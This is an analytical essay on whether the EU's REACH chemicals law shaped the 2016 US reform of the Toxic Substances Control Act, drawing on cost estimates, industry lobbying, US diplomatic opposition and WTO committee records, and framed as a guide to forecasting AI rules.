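# Did EU REACH reshape US chemical law, and what does the answer predict for AI rules?

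## The two chemical laws, and how one jurisdiction's rules can change another's

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's law on industrial chemicals. When the EU adopted it in 2006, no other jurisdiction required as much of chemical companies. Its American counterpart is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which Congress rewrote in June 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act (the Lautenberg Act). Whether REACH brought about that rewrite, and how, matters for artificial intelligence because the EU has again legislated early. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, many of them American. Anyone who forecasts that American law will follow needs some idea of when and why that happens, and the chemical laws are old enough to examine for evidence.

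### TSCA as Congress first wrote it

TSCA was meant to prevent harm from chemicals. In a 1971 report, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, urged the federal government to deal with chemicals before they reached air, water or people, and to hold new ones to safety standards. According to *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH* (2008), the law professor John Applegate's detailed comparison of the American and European statutes, Congress kept that aim but gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) much weaker means of achieving it.

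TSCA divided industrial chemicals into those already on sale and new ones. (Pesticides, drugs, food and cosmetics fall under other statutes.) EPA listed the existing chemicals in an inventory, which it first published in July 1979. The list included about 62,000 substances, and their makers could keep selling them without supplying any safety data.

A company that wanted to sell a new chemical had to give EPA 90 days' notice, with the chemical's structure, its intended uses and any test results the company already had, but it did not have to run any tests. If EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could start selling, a default that lasted until 2016, according to Uyesato and Bergkamp's *Reformed TSCA and REACH*. *Chemical Regulation* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the share of these notices with no health or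 safety test data at 85 percent. This is unsurprising, since a test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. EPA staff filled the gap by comparing each new chemical with similar, already tested ones, with mixed results.

Still, this half of the law had some effect. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994), EPA had by then reviewed 23,971 new chemicals and taken some action on about a tenth of them. In 974 cases the company dropped its plans once EPA signalled that it would want tests or controls.

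For the 62,000 older substances, EPA needed evidence that a chemical might be risky before it could require the tests that would produce such evidence. To make a company test a chemical, the agency had to issue a formal rule, which meant showing that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. Wendy Cleland-Hamnett, who ran EPA's toxics office, described this problem to the science writer Charles Schmidt, who calls it a catch-22 in *TSCA 2.0* (2016).

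EPA could also demand tests without any evidence of toxicity if companies made a chemical in substantial quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. But this also required a formal rule, which EPA officials told GAO took between two and ten years to finish. By 2009 the agency had required tests on about 200 chemicals. In 1994 it was reviewing the risks of about 100 existing chemicals a year. At that pace, reviewing the 16,000 or more that it considered potentially worrying would have taken until about 2150.

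Even when EPA had the evidence, Section 6 of TSCA, which let the agency restrict or ban existing chemicals, set further conditions. EPA had to find an "unreasonable risk". Congress never defined that phrase, but it required the agency to weigh a chemical's harm against its usefulness, the substitutes for it and the economic effects of a restriction. EPA then had to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. It also had to support all this with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than courts apply to most agency rules.

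### The asbestos ruling

EPA chose asbestos, which had one of the worst records of any industrial material, as its test case for section 6. The agency announced in 1979 that it intended to regulate asbestos, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in July 1989 issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 148 lives if the benefits were discounted, or 202 if they were not, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2 million to $5.5 million per life saved.

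Manufacturers sued, and on 18 October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court gave several reasons. One was that EPA had estimated exposure to some products by analogy with others, but did not tell the public it would do so until the hearings had closed. Another was that EPA had left many health benefits without a number or a dollar value, and the judges refused to let unquantified benefits justify any cost, however high.

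The least burdensome test did the most lasting damage. EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) quotes the passage in which the court held that the agency should have worked out how many lives a milder regulation would save, and at what cost. EPA could impose a ban only after showing that the milder measures Congress had listed, such as warning labels, would be inadequate. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that wanted the law changed, told Schmidt that a study thorough enough to show this was virtually infeasible.

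EPA did not appeal or reissue the rule with better evidence, and it never again used the old section 6 to ban a chemical. Part of the asbestos rule survived. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper and any new use of asbestos as still illegal.

Accounts of TSCA's record give different totals, mostly because they count different things. The 1994 GAO report lists all nine chemicals that EPA had issued rules to control in almost 18 years. Five were existing chemicals: PCBs (used mainly in electrical equipment), CFCs in spray cans, one type of dioxin waste, asbestos, and hexavalent chromium in commercial cooling towers. The other four were new ingredients for metalworking fluids, though EPA's *Regulation of Chemicals under Section 6(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* shows three actions for that group. EPA issued no more of these rules after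 the 1991 ruling, so GAO's *Chemical Regulation* still gave five existing chemicals in 2013.

EPA therefore restricted only five existing chemicals before 2016, and even that count is generous, because Congress had ordered the PCB rule, the dioxin rule only stopped one company from disposing of its waste, and the court had struck down most of the asbestos rule. *A Second Act for Risk-Based Chemicals Regulation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares this record with EPA's review of several hundred active ingredients in pesticides, carried out over roughly the same decades under a different statute. The agency could evidently assess chemicals when the law gave it workable powers.

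Rothschild, who went through EPA's archives, argues that the requirement to weigh costs and benefits did not doom the asbestos ban, as is usually thought. In Rothschild's account, EPA lost years to a quarrel with the White House budget office over which agency should regulate asbestos, and it declined to quantify benefits that it could have quantified with information already available. With those numbers, Rothschild argues, the ban was defensible. If that is right, TSCA was less broken than people in Washington believed. But their belief matters more than its accuracy in explaining the 2016 law. Many members of Congress had thought the statute a failure since long before REACH existed.

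### How REACH works

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out to replace more than forty directives and regulations on chemicals, it had the American record to learn from. Applegate reads the Commission's 2001 strategy paper as an extended critique of TSCA, and REACH as the legislation that resulted. So the earliest influence was of US law on EU law, largely as a source of mistakes to avoid.

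REACH starts with registration. Any company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance in the EU each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties and effects. This requirement applies to both old and new substances. Under the principle of "no data, no market", a company may not sell a substance it has not registered. The amount of data required rises at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, from basic physical properties and short laboratory tests for the smallest volumes to long animal studies for the largest. Since companies could not test tens of thousands of existing substances at once, the EU set staggered deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with the largest volumes and the worst hazards.

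At 10 tonnes a year or more, the company must also write a chemical safety report that sets out the substance's hazards. If the substance proves dangerous, the company must estimate who is exposed to it in each use and how much they are exposed to, then describe the conditions that keep the exposure safe. It passes those conditions down the supply chain to the firms that buy the substance.

The next step is evaluation, in which the agency checks a share of the dossiers and national authorities look into particular substances that worry them. After either check, the authorities can demand more data through a decision addressed to the companies concerned, whereas EPA would have had to write a rule.

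Authorisation applies to "substances of very high concern", which include substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, and substances that persist and build up in living things. The EU puts these on a candidate list and moves some of them to a further list, Annex XIV, which received its first six entries in February 2011. After a set date, nobody may use an Annex XIV substance without permission for that use. To get permission, a company generally must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

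Finally, through restriction, the EU can limit or ban any substance that poses an unacceptable risk, whatever the tonnage. Here the authorities have to make the case, much as EPA did under section 6. REACH therefore reverses TSCA less completely than is commonly said. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2007), which compared the two laws for the Senate, is right that TSCA placed the burden of proof on the regulator while REACH generally places it on the company. But once a company has registered with a complete dossier, it can sell its product before any official has studied the contents. Applegate also stresses that REACH, like TSCA, takes account of degrees of risk, priorities and cost.

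### One solvent under both laws

Take an imaginary solvent that a company has sold since 1970. It makes 50 tonnes a year in Ohio and another 50 in Belgium.

Under TSCA as it stood before 2016, the Ohio solvent goes onto the 1979 inventory, and the company's duty to supply data more or less ends there. In the 1990s EPA and industry launched a voluntary programme to gather basic data on heavily used chemicals, but it covered those above a million pounds a year, or about 450 tonnes, and the solvent falls far short. Now suppose that in 2005 a university laboratory reports tumours in rats. EPA can write a rule requiring the company to run its own tests, which will take somewhere between two and ten years. If the tests confirm the tumours, EPA can begin work under section 6. It must then estimate the costs and benefits of a label, a partial ban and a full ban before it picks one, and defend each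 estimate in court. The company goes on selling the solvent throughout. (Had it invented the solvent in 2005, it would have sent EPA a notice, probably with no toxicity data, and gone to market three months later unless EPA objected.)

The Belgian plant's 50 tonnes put the solvent above the 10-tonne threshold. The company has to register it by the last deadline, in 2018, with the tests for its tonnage band and a safety report. If the EU had already classed the solvent as a carcinogen, the deadline would have been 2010. The company has to include the rat tumour findings in its dossier. If European authorities conclude that the solvent causes cancer in people, they can put it on the candidate list and then on Annex XIV, after which the company must apply for permission or stop.

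The two laws place the burden of proof differently, so if nobody acts, a solvent stays on the market in the United States but must be withdrawn in the EU.

### Forty years in order

The main dates run as follows.

- 1976: President Gerald Ford signs TSCA on 11 October, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* records.
- 1979: EPA publishes its inventory of existing chemicals.
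- 1989: EPA issues the asbestos ban.
- 1991: The Fifth Circuit strikes most of it down.
- 1994: GAO suggests that Congress shift to industry some of the burden of compiling data on existing chemicals.
- 2001: The European Commission publishes its strategy paper, and two years later the draft of REACH.
- 2006: The EU adopts REACH, which enters into force on 1 June 2007.
- 2007: GAO compares REACH with TSCA at the request of two Democratic senators, Barbara Boxer and Frank Lautenberg.
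- 2010: The first REACH registration deadline passes. Members of both houses of Congress introduce bills to overhaul TSCA.
- 2013: Lautenberg and a Republican senator, David Vitter, introduce the first bipartisan bill, two weeks before Lautenberg's death.
- 2016: President Barack Obama signs the Lautenberg Act on 22 June.

The sequence fits the idea that REACH prompted American reform, since the bills in this list all came after it, but it fits other explanations too. The 1994 entry shows that shifting work from EPA to the companies had already been proposed in Washington twelve years before REACH became law, so Congress did not need Europe for the idea. Other jurisdictions also revised their chemical laws, Canada in 1999 and Japan, South Korea and China between 2003 and 2013. These dates come from Abelkop and Graham (2015), in *Regulation of Chemical Risks*, a study with funding from the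 American Chemistry Council (ACC), the main trade association of large US chemical producers. They think countries rarely copy one another's environmental reforms word for word, but often borrow and adapt concepts.

### How a foreign rule can change a domestic one

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for one way strict rules spread, after the state whose car emission standards led others to tighten theirs. Heyen (2012), in *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*, applies the idea to chemicals. When a large market applies a demanding rule to imports, foreign companies pay to comply so they can keep their customers there. At home, they then compete with firms that haven't paid to comply, which gives them a reason to ask their own government to adopt a similar rule. Heyen notes that REACH met the economic preconditions because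 the chemical industry is highly global, Europe is an attractive export market, and the law covers imports.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford's term, the Brussels Effect, is wider than the California effect, which in Heyen's account must include a change in the home country's law. The Brussels Effect has two forms. In the de facto form, companies apply an EU rule to everything they sell worldwide, without any other government having to act. In the de jure form, other governments write the rule into their own law. If the solvent company also dropped an EU-restricted use from its American range, that would be de facto, while an act of Congress requiring it to do so would be de jure.

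The de facto form depends on non-divisibility, meaning that a company finds it cheaper or easier to meet one standard everywhere than to run separate versions. REACH meets this condition only in part. A restriction may well push a company to reformulate a product worldwide, because two recipes cost more than one. Registration doesn't create that pressure, because filing a dossier in Helsinki doesn't change the solvent a company makes in Ohio.

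Convergence, meaning that two legal systems become more alike, is also an ambiguous term. Written laws can converge while enforcement does not, and companies can change their conduct worldwide while one country's statute stays the same. A claim that REACH reshaped American chemical regulation could refer to written law, enforcement or company conduct, and evidence of change in one is not evidence of change in the others.

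The 2016 Lautenberg Act has three candidate explanations. The first is the California effect, which works through firms' compliance costs. If it is correct, American companies that export to Europe should have asked Congress for duties like REACH's, especially the duty to supply data before selling a chemical, and the act should contain those duties.

Evidence of trade pressure would lie elsewhere, in European officials pressing Washington, or in American negotiators and legislators worrying about access to the European market. It is reasonable to suspect such pressure, because the Commission declared its ambition to make REACH a global standard before the regulation was in force.

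Domestic politics alone could explain the US reform. On this account, Congress acted because TSCA had failed and the states had stepped in, passing more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards by the 2010s, according to Rothschild. Manufacturers then wanted one federal rule to displace the state ones (preemption). If this is right, we would expect industry to have asked for preemption first and the statute to have repaired the specific defects Americans had complained about since 1991.

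These explanations can overlap. For instance, a state legislature might borrow an idea from REACH and then put pressure on Congress that looks entirely American. The dates alone cannot separate the explanations, so the evidence has to come from the text of the 2016 law and the record of who asked for what, starting with the companies that had paid to comply with REACH.

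## The case that compliance costs changed what American firms wanted

*Jumping the Pond* (Sachs 2009) makes the fullest argument that REACH would change American law by changing what American companies wanted. It appeared while those companies were still preparing their first registrations. Sachs, a law professor, relies on the California effect but gives governments a further reason to follow a strict foreign rule. Exporters may lobby for it, and adopting it costs little once the biggest companies already comply. Heyen lists Sachs with the legal scholars Joanne Scott and Veerle Heyvaert among the writers who thought REACH could have wide influence abroad.

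Suppose the solvent company ships part of its Ohio output to Germany, while a competitor in Indiana sells only to Americans. The Ohio company pays for toxicity tests because the German orders are worth more than the tests cost, and it can't recover that money whatever Congress does. If Congress then demanded the same data, the Ohio company would send EPA the results it already had, while the Indiana company would have to start paying laboratories. The Ohio company probably wouldn't have to repeat its studies, since the United States is a party to agreements on accepting other countries' chemical test data through the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy market economies.

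Sachs also allows for a milder effect, in which companies that have got used to REACH fight less hard against testing rules at home. Someone else would then still have to push for the law, whereas the California effect requires companies to ask for it themselves.

### The European law of 1979

In Vogel's earlier example from chemicals, American law influenced European law. After Congress passed TSCA in 1976, European chemical companies began to support a Europe-wide law modelled on it. In 1979 the European Community, the EU's forerunner, adopted a law on new chemicals. It exempted everything on the market by September 1981, much as TSCA had exempted the substances on EPA's inventory. It went further than TSCA by requiring companies to test new chemicals.

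Sachs says the companies gave their support because they wanted a counterweight to the United States and wanted to keep TSCA from creating barriers to transatlantic trade. So a chemical industry will sometimes back a stricter law at home because of one abroad. But this is weaker evidence for the cost mechanism, since neither reason has much to do with exporters wanting rivals that don't export to bear the same costs. Companies that sold across European borders would also have had reason to prefer a single Community law to separate national ones, with or without TSCA.

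### Bradford's conditions, applied to chemicals

In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) complains that earlier writers on the California effect relied on anecdotes to explain how far it extends. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect: a large market, the regulatory capacity to police it, a willingness to set strict rules, targets that cannot move out of the regulator's reach, and non-divisibility.

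Chemicals easily meet the condition on market size. The European chemical market was the largest in the world in 2007, at €537 billion. In *European Chemical Policy and the United States*, Ackerman, Stanton and Massey (2006) estimated how much the American industry depended on it. They took output in 43 states and removed drugs, farm chemicals and polymers (the long-chain molecules in plastics), which REACH does not require companies to register. That left about half, or $234 billion in 2004. About 6 percent of that, or $13.7 billion, was exported to the EU. Those exports supported some 54,000 jobs, including jobs at suppliers.

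That 6 percent also means most American chemical output never went to Europe, though the large companies were much more exposed. Exporters do sometimes lose a market they could have kept. Ackerman and colleagues offer genetically modified maize as a warning. American farmers planted more and more of it, reaching 32 percent of the maize area in 2004, while European consumers refused to eat it and exporters couldn't reliably keep the conventional crop separate.

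Regulatory capacity was less certain at first. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) opened only in June 2008, with tens of thousands of registrations on the way and 27 member states to coordinate. But *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance* (Pasquier, 2022), a dissertation by a former chemical company lawyer, identifies keeping unregistered products out of the market as the most important power. The agency can do this without proving that a product is dangerous.

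REACH was clearly stricter than US law. The Commission expected companies to register 30,000 substances, of which about 1,400 would need authorisation. By then, EPA had restricted five existing chemicals in three decades.

Whether a rule meets Bradford's condition about targets depends on what it regulates. A chemical company can't move its European customers the way a bank can move its capital to another country. Sachs makes a related distinction between rules on products and rules on processes. Tighter EU emission limits for cement kilns don't affect a kiln in Texas, but REACH applies to a solvent sold in Europe wherever it was made. A company can still withdraw individual substances from the European market. Black (2008), in *Chemical Reaction*, quotes a consultant who knew of a company that was unsure whether some of its chemicals earned enough in Europe to justify even the preliminary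 paperwork. Air Products, a large American gas manufacturer, told Black that it had no plans to drop any.

Non-divisibility is the hardest condition for chemicals to meet, and how far its absence matters depends partly on how much companies had to pay.

### What REACH cost

The estimates come from the European Commission, industry-funded studies, the ACC, and Ackerman and Massey, who worked first as a pair and then with Stanton. A consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, later estimated what companies had spent on the first round of registrations.

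| Estimate | Whose costs | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2003 | All companies selling in the EU | €2.3 billion over 11 years | €210 million |
| Ackerman and Massey, 2004 | All companies selling in the EU | €3.5 billion over 11 years | €315 million |
| Industry-funded studies | All companies selling in the EU | Up to €10 billion (Heyen) or €13 billion (Sachs) | Up to €0.9 billion or €1.2 billion |
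| Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, 2012 | All companies selling in the EU | €2.1 billion for the first round alone | n/a |
| ACC | US companies | $400 million over 11 years | $36 million |
| Ackerman and colleagues, 2006 | US exporters | n/a | $14 million |

The estimates vary partly because they were made at different times. The Commission's early drafts would have made companies test and register polymers, and its own estimate fell when it dropped that requirement in 2003. Studies also differ in what they count. Direct costs are testing, analysis and paperwork. Some studies add indirect costs, such as higher prices for factories that buy chemicals or problems when a supplier withdraws one, which are much harder to estimate. But the €13 billion that Sachs cites covers only direct costs, so indirect costs can't explain why it is more than five times the Commission's figure.

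The consultancy's figure suggests that the Commission underestimated the cost. Companies had spent nearly all of the Commission's eleven-year estimate by the first deadline, with the 2013 and 2018 deadlines still to come. Tripling that spending would not give a sound estimate of the total, because the first round covered the largest volumes and the worst hazards and so included many of the most expensive dossiers.

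Ackerman and colleagues estimated that REACH would cost American exporters $14 million a year. They took the earlier finding that it would cost about a tenth of one percent of sales, assumed that American exporters would pay the same share as European companies, and applied it to $13.7 billion in exports. That share is probably too low for American exporters, because they can spread the cost of a dossier only over their European sales, whereas a European producer can spread it over everything it sells in its home market. The ACC's own figure comes to about a quarter of one percent of those exports. At either rate, an exporter would pay the cost and keep selling in Europe, whatever American officials were then telling European governments about the burden.

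But these are averages, and registration does not cost in proportion to sales. According to Black, the fee was €1,600 for a substance sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year and €31,000 for one sold at 1,000 tonnes or more, with reductions for smaller companies. Tests and paperwork come on top. Suppose that the whole bill, at around seven times the fee, is €12,120 for a substance that a company sells at 3 tonnes a year, and €210,000 for one that it sells at 3,000 tonnes. Over ten years:

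- the company sells 30 tonnes of the small-volume substance, so registration costs €12,120 ÷ 30, or €404 a tonne;
- it sells 30,000 tonnes of the large-volume substance, so registration costs €210,000 ÷ 30,000, or €7 a tonne.

The larger bill is 17 times the smaller one, but the company spreads it over a thousand times as much product.

This gives big exporters a reason to want an American REACH. Under such a law, a small company with no European business would face something like the €404, while a large competitor that had already registered in Europe would pay very little more. But by the same arithmetic, the exporter's original burden is slight. For the cost mechanism to work, compliance has to be cheap enough that companies stay in Europe and expensive enough that they will put political effort into making others pay too. At €7 a tonne, few bulk producers seem likely to bother. Specialty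 producers would care more about the cost, but many of them are small, and an American law would make them pay it again on whatever they sell only at home.

### Dow and DuPont

Dow is the best example in support of the cost mechanism. ECHA's 2008 profile of the company, *Large chemical company will pre-register about 800 substances*, reports that 37 percent of Dow's $54 billion in annual sales came from Europe. Dow had taken part in the Commission's consultation in 2004 and set up a REACH office in late 2006. It was introducing more than 20 new work processes and training staff outside the EU, and it had included its REACH goals in its worldwide sustainability targets for 2015. According to Sachs, Dow announced in early 2008 that it would prepare REACH-standard dossiers on all its products, including those it did not sell in Europe.

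If Dow meant to gather the data anyway, an American law requiring it would have cost the company almost nothing and its less prepared competitors a good deal. Dow also publicly called REACH a "significant opportunity" for the industry to protect the environment and preserve its future in Europe. Few American companies were in Dow's position, though. Dow did a third of its manufacturing in Europe, so REACH affected it almost as a domestic law would. Black quotes a consultant as saying that American chemical companies in general were "not crazy about REACH" and were just getting over the shock.

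DuPont talked about regulation as a source of business. In its statement on REACH, the company promises that everything it makes in or ships to the EU will comply, and presents its scientific and regulatory expertise as a way to meet demand for safer products. In March 2010 Linda Fisher, DuPont's chief sustainability officer, told a Senate committee that a stronger federal programme would "spur growth in the industry", according to the safety magazine ISHN. She mentioned the EU and Canada as places that had already modernised their laws.

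This motive differs from wanting rivals to share a cost, because it rests on the idea that regulation creates buyers for new products. There is some evidence for that idea. An engineer at American Power Conversion, which makes electrical equipment, said that more than a decade of work on lead-free solder had produced few results before the EU banned lead solder in electronics in 2006. But Michael Walls of the ACC argued that REACH would take money away from research. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund replied that REACH had reduced the requirements for new chemicals compared with the old European rules, and so removed a reason to stick with old chemicals. The argument continues. *A turning point in European chemicals policy* (Ujaczki and Backmann, 2026) contrasts pride in Europe's strict rules with the charge that they have held back manufacturing and innovation.

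### A file can stay in Europe

The EU's ban on hazardous substances in electronics, which Sachs discusses, is an example of non-divisibility. In 2003 the EU prohibited six substances, including lead, in most electronic goods. Manufacturers in China, Korea, Taiwan and Japan redesigned their products because they did not want to run separate production lines for Europe and everywhere else. China and California then banned the same six substances. In a short brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Vogel generalises that multinationals, including American ones, are adopting European product standards for everything they sell.

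A registration dossier doesn't change the solvent, so the Ohio company can sell it in Michigan without the data. This weakens the argument that compliance costs gave exporters a reason to want US law changed. When an exporter has to redesign a product and sells the new version everywhere, each unit it sells at home costs more to make, and it wants the law changed because a rival with the old design can undercut it. The Ohio company can charge the cost of the dossier to its German sales and compete with the Indiana company on the same terms as before. It might still welcome a law that made the Indiana company pay for tests, but it has lost nothing at home that it needs Congress to restore.

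Companies also often put up with divergent rules. American and European standards differ for car emissions, pesticide residues and cosmetics. In later Senate testimony, DuPont's Fisher (2013) described running global programmes to keep products in line with "the various product regulatory programs around the world", which suggests that the company had learned to manage the differences. Heyen points out that Bradford nevertheless mentions REACH as a case of the Brussels Effect.

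The best reply, which draws on Sachs, is that what companies learned from testing chemicals for REACH had consequences in the United States. Section 8(e) of TSCA already required companies to tell EPA when they obtained information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk, including results from tests done for REACH. EPA could also use European data to justify demanding further tests. ECHA publishes much of what it receives, so plaintiffs' lawyers and buyers at large retailers can read it. The head of the American soap makers' association said, "An adverse finding about a chemical anywhere creates problems for that chemical everywhere."

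That is a good argument that REACH would affect American companies without any new American law. It is a much weaker argument that they would want such a law, and it applies mainly to a company that would rather have EPA declare its chemical safe than leave the question to retailers and juries. The original logic holds up best for restrictions, which do force changes in products.

Pasquier disagrees about divisibility and argues that chemical markets do push companies toward a single high standard. In this account, REACH became the industry's working standard worldwide, and national laws then changed, including American law in 2016. But Pasquier also thinks market forces needed help. The United States campaigned diplomatically against REACH while it was still a draft. If European officials had not resisted that campaign until companies began to comply, exporters would have had no compliance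 costs to recover.

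## The case that trade pressure and European diplomacy moved the United States

American officials worked against REACH from February 2001, when the Commission published its strategy paper, until at least 2006, when the European Parliament was preparing its final votes. During those years and for several more, the EU defended the law to its trading partners at the World Trade Organization (WTO). European diplomats clearly won that contest, but the evidence that their success also moved Congress is much weaker.

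### The American campaign

Much of the record comes from *A Special Interest Case Study* (2004), which the Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform prepared for Representative Henry Waxman. The staff were attacking a Republican administration in an election year, but they quoted at length from emails, cables and memos that a small Boston nonprofit had collected, some through freedom of information requests and some from anonymous sources.

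In 2001 the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative's office began meeting with the ACC, Dow, DuPont and others to hear their concerns. The officials urged the industry to settle on a position quickly, while the EU was still drafting REACH. Industry representatives replied that most governments had barely heard of the plan and asked the American officials to tell them about it.

According to Pasquier, the two sides worked out a joint strategy at the ACC's offices in January 2002. In its position paper, the Commerce Department warned of job losses and repeated an ACC estimate that REACH would cost American firms $8 billion in extra testing over a decade.

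On 21 March 2002 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, sent a cable to 36 diplomatic posts outside the EU. He told them to raise REACH with ministries and local businesses and to describe it as costly, burdensome and possibly unworkable. According to the cable, $8.8 billion worth of products were at risk of bans or severe restrictions because of four chemicals. That number came from a draft ACC study, which assumed that the EU could stop importing American computers and other goods. The minority staff found no sign that anyone in government had checked it.

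A year later the work was more organised. Catherine Novelli, a senior official in the Trade Representative's office, asked the chemical industry and Intel to write "themes" for the government to use, and they presented these on 3 April 2003. On 29 April Powell sent a second cable, this time to posts in the EU, which included all 11 of the industry's themes. One theme was that the EU should go through international bodies before acting alone, and Powell complained in the cable that the Commission had departed from its cooperation with the OECD.

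An email about the April meeting listed Germany, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland as priorities and divided countries among business representatives, with Intel's representative taking Ireland. It also mentioned the need to "neutralize" the environmental arguments of Sweden and Finland.

EPA also took part. In March 2002 the head of its chemicals control division went to Germany with ACC representatives and recommended voluntary measures to German officials. In March 2003 the American ambassador in Athens met Dow executives to discuss how to approach the Greek government. Dow changed its position only after the law had passed, and five years after the Athens meeting it promised to prepare REACH-standard dossiers for everything it sold.

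The campaign lasted until the end of the legislative process. On 8 June 2006, the United States and other countries published a joint statement asking for changes before the Parliament's second reading. Agence Europe's *EU trade partners rise up against REACH, headed by Americans* (2006) lists 13 signatories, including Japan, India, Brazil and South Africa, while Pasquier counts 14. They criticized the law's workability, opacity and possible effects on trade.

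The ACC did not hide its part in the lobbying campaign. Its president, Greg Lebedev, told Chemical Week that members would be "mad as hell" if the administration had not lobbied for American manufacturers, according to Mokhiber's *U.S. Bullies Europeans on Chemical Testing*, an opinion column hostile to the campaign.

### What REACH lost

In his April 2003 cable, Powell asked the EU to exempt some polymers, ease the rules on chemicals in manufactured articles such as toys and textiles, and study the law's effects more fully. The Commission's formal proposal that October exempted polymers from registration and relaxed the rules on articles. By then the Commission had also announced a new impact assessment. Between the cable and the proposal, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, wrote to the Commission's president to express concern. The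 trade officials had hoped that European "heavyweights" would intervene in this way. In its annual report, the ACC told members that its efforts, including "a major intervention by the U.S. government", had brought significant concessions.

It is hard to say how many of those concessions the Americans won, because European companies wanted most of the same things. In March 2002 the American ambassador in Berlin reported that a joint paper by the German government, industry and unions echoed many American positions. The ambassador took this as a success, but German unions already had their own reason to protect jobs at chemical plants. In November 2005 the European Parliament weakened the bill again, and ENN's *EU Hopes To Reach Deal on Landmark Chemicals Bill Next Month* attributes this to fears about jobs.

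Many Europeans came to think that the campaign had backfired. Pasquier heard this in interviews with industry and public affairs officials, and cites the observation of Bjorn Hansen, a European chemicals official, that the Americans had broken a tacit rule against one government lobbying another country's private citizens. The quarrel over the Iraq war may also have made European politicians readier to stand up to Washington. When Waxman's staff published the documents, the spokesman for the Commission's Washington delegation compared them to a film script (EU Commission Delegation, *EU Spokesman Anthony Gooch's on the Waxman Report*, 2004). TACD (2006), a forum of European and American consumer groups, was still condemning the lobbying in August 2006.

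The campaign failed in its main aim, since the law kept both universal registration and the rule that companies must supply the data. That failure doesn't show that American pressure helped the law to pass. Pasquier says only that the pressure "may have" strengthened European leaders' resolve.

The campaign probably made REACH better known in the United States. More than 50 American health, labour and environmental groups wrote to President George W. Bush in November 2002 asking the administration to stop, and more than 70 wrote in September 2003. Groups that might have had little reason to follow a European regulation now had a domestic grievance about it. Waxman later co-sponsored a 2010 House bill to overhaul TSCA.

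### The WTO committee

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments regulate products to protect health or the environment, on two main conditions. They must treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic goods, and they must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Members have to notify one another of draft rules that might affect trade, and a committee meets several times a year to hear complaints. The committee cannot strike a rule down, so a government that wants a ruling has to bring a formal case under the WTO's separate dispute procedure.

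Pasquier read the committee's minutes meeting by meeting. In March 2003 the American representative argued that REACH was too costly and complicated for the risks it addressed, and that it would favour European manufacturers in their home market. Canada, Japan, South Korea, China, Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Chile supported the United States. Chile worried that manufacturers might switch from copper to materials such as PVC.

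Other countries made more specific objections. In 2004 Japan said that an Asian exporter often could not know every substance in a product that had passed through a long supply chain. It also objected to registering both a polymer and its monomers (the small molecules that make it up), because this would duplicate work. Singapore, speaking for the countries of South-East Asia, argued that rules that were the same for all firms could still be harder for foreign firms to follow. It asked the EU to make sure companies would have to test each substance only once.

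In response, the EU invited foreign governments to join its online public consultation in mid-2003 and kept considering their comments after the deadline. It formally notified the WTO of the proposal in January 2004 and sent officials to explain it at many meetings. It refused Singapore's request for a single registration per substance, but encouraged companies to register jointly and share the costs of data. It also made concessions in the final law, which exempts chemically unaltered ores and minerals, requires companies to register monomers instead of polymers, and encourages but does not require them to switch to safer chemicals.

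From 2004 the complaints became milder. Delegates from China, Chile, Thailand and Taiwan thanked the EU for its openness. After REACH passed, members mostly asked about guidance documents, small firms and joint registration. The minutes contain no comments from them on REACH after 2014.

No government ever brought a formal case, though one had seemed possible in 2006. BakeryandSnacks' *US and others protest EU's draft chemicals law* (2006), a report on a food-industry news site, described the joint statement as carrying a threat of WTO action. In *Worries Mount Over New EU Regs*, an American spokesman said, "I can't speculate" about whether there would be a case.

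Pasquier gives most of the credit to European diplomacy, which bought time until companies had started to comply. American negotiators also made things easier for the EU, because they complained that it had bypassed the OECD but never proposed a detailed alternative. REACH itself was probably a further obstacle, since it applies the same duties to a substance whether it is made in Ohio or Belgium. The United States would have had to show that those duties were heavier than necessary, which would have been harder to argue once American companies were meeting them.

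### The 2010 deadline

The EU's best evidence against the charge that REACH was unworkable came from the first registration deadline, on 30 November 2010. By then companies had filed 24,675 dossiers covering 4,300 substances, about as many as officials had expected. Large companies filed 86 percent of the dossiers.

Nineteen percent of the dossiers, or about 4,700, came from "only representatives". A manufacturer outside the EU cannot register a substance itself. The Ohio solvent company would have to either leave registration to its German customer, as the importer, or appoint a firm in the EU to register as its only representative. The 19 percent therefore understates how much foreign production was registered, because it leaves out everything that importers registered.

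The EU's representative told the committee in March 2011 that these numbers disproved the complaints about complexity. That was largely true for large exporters, but the numbers are much weaker evidence about small ones, most of which had until 2013 or 2018 to register. Pasquier found no evidence that the EU's chemical imports fell or that poorer countries' share of them shrank.

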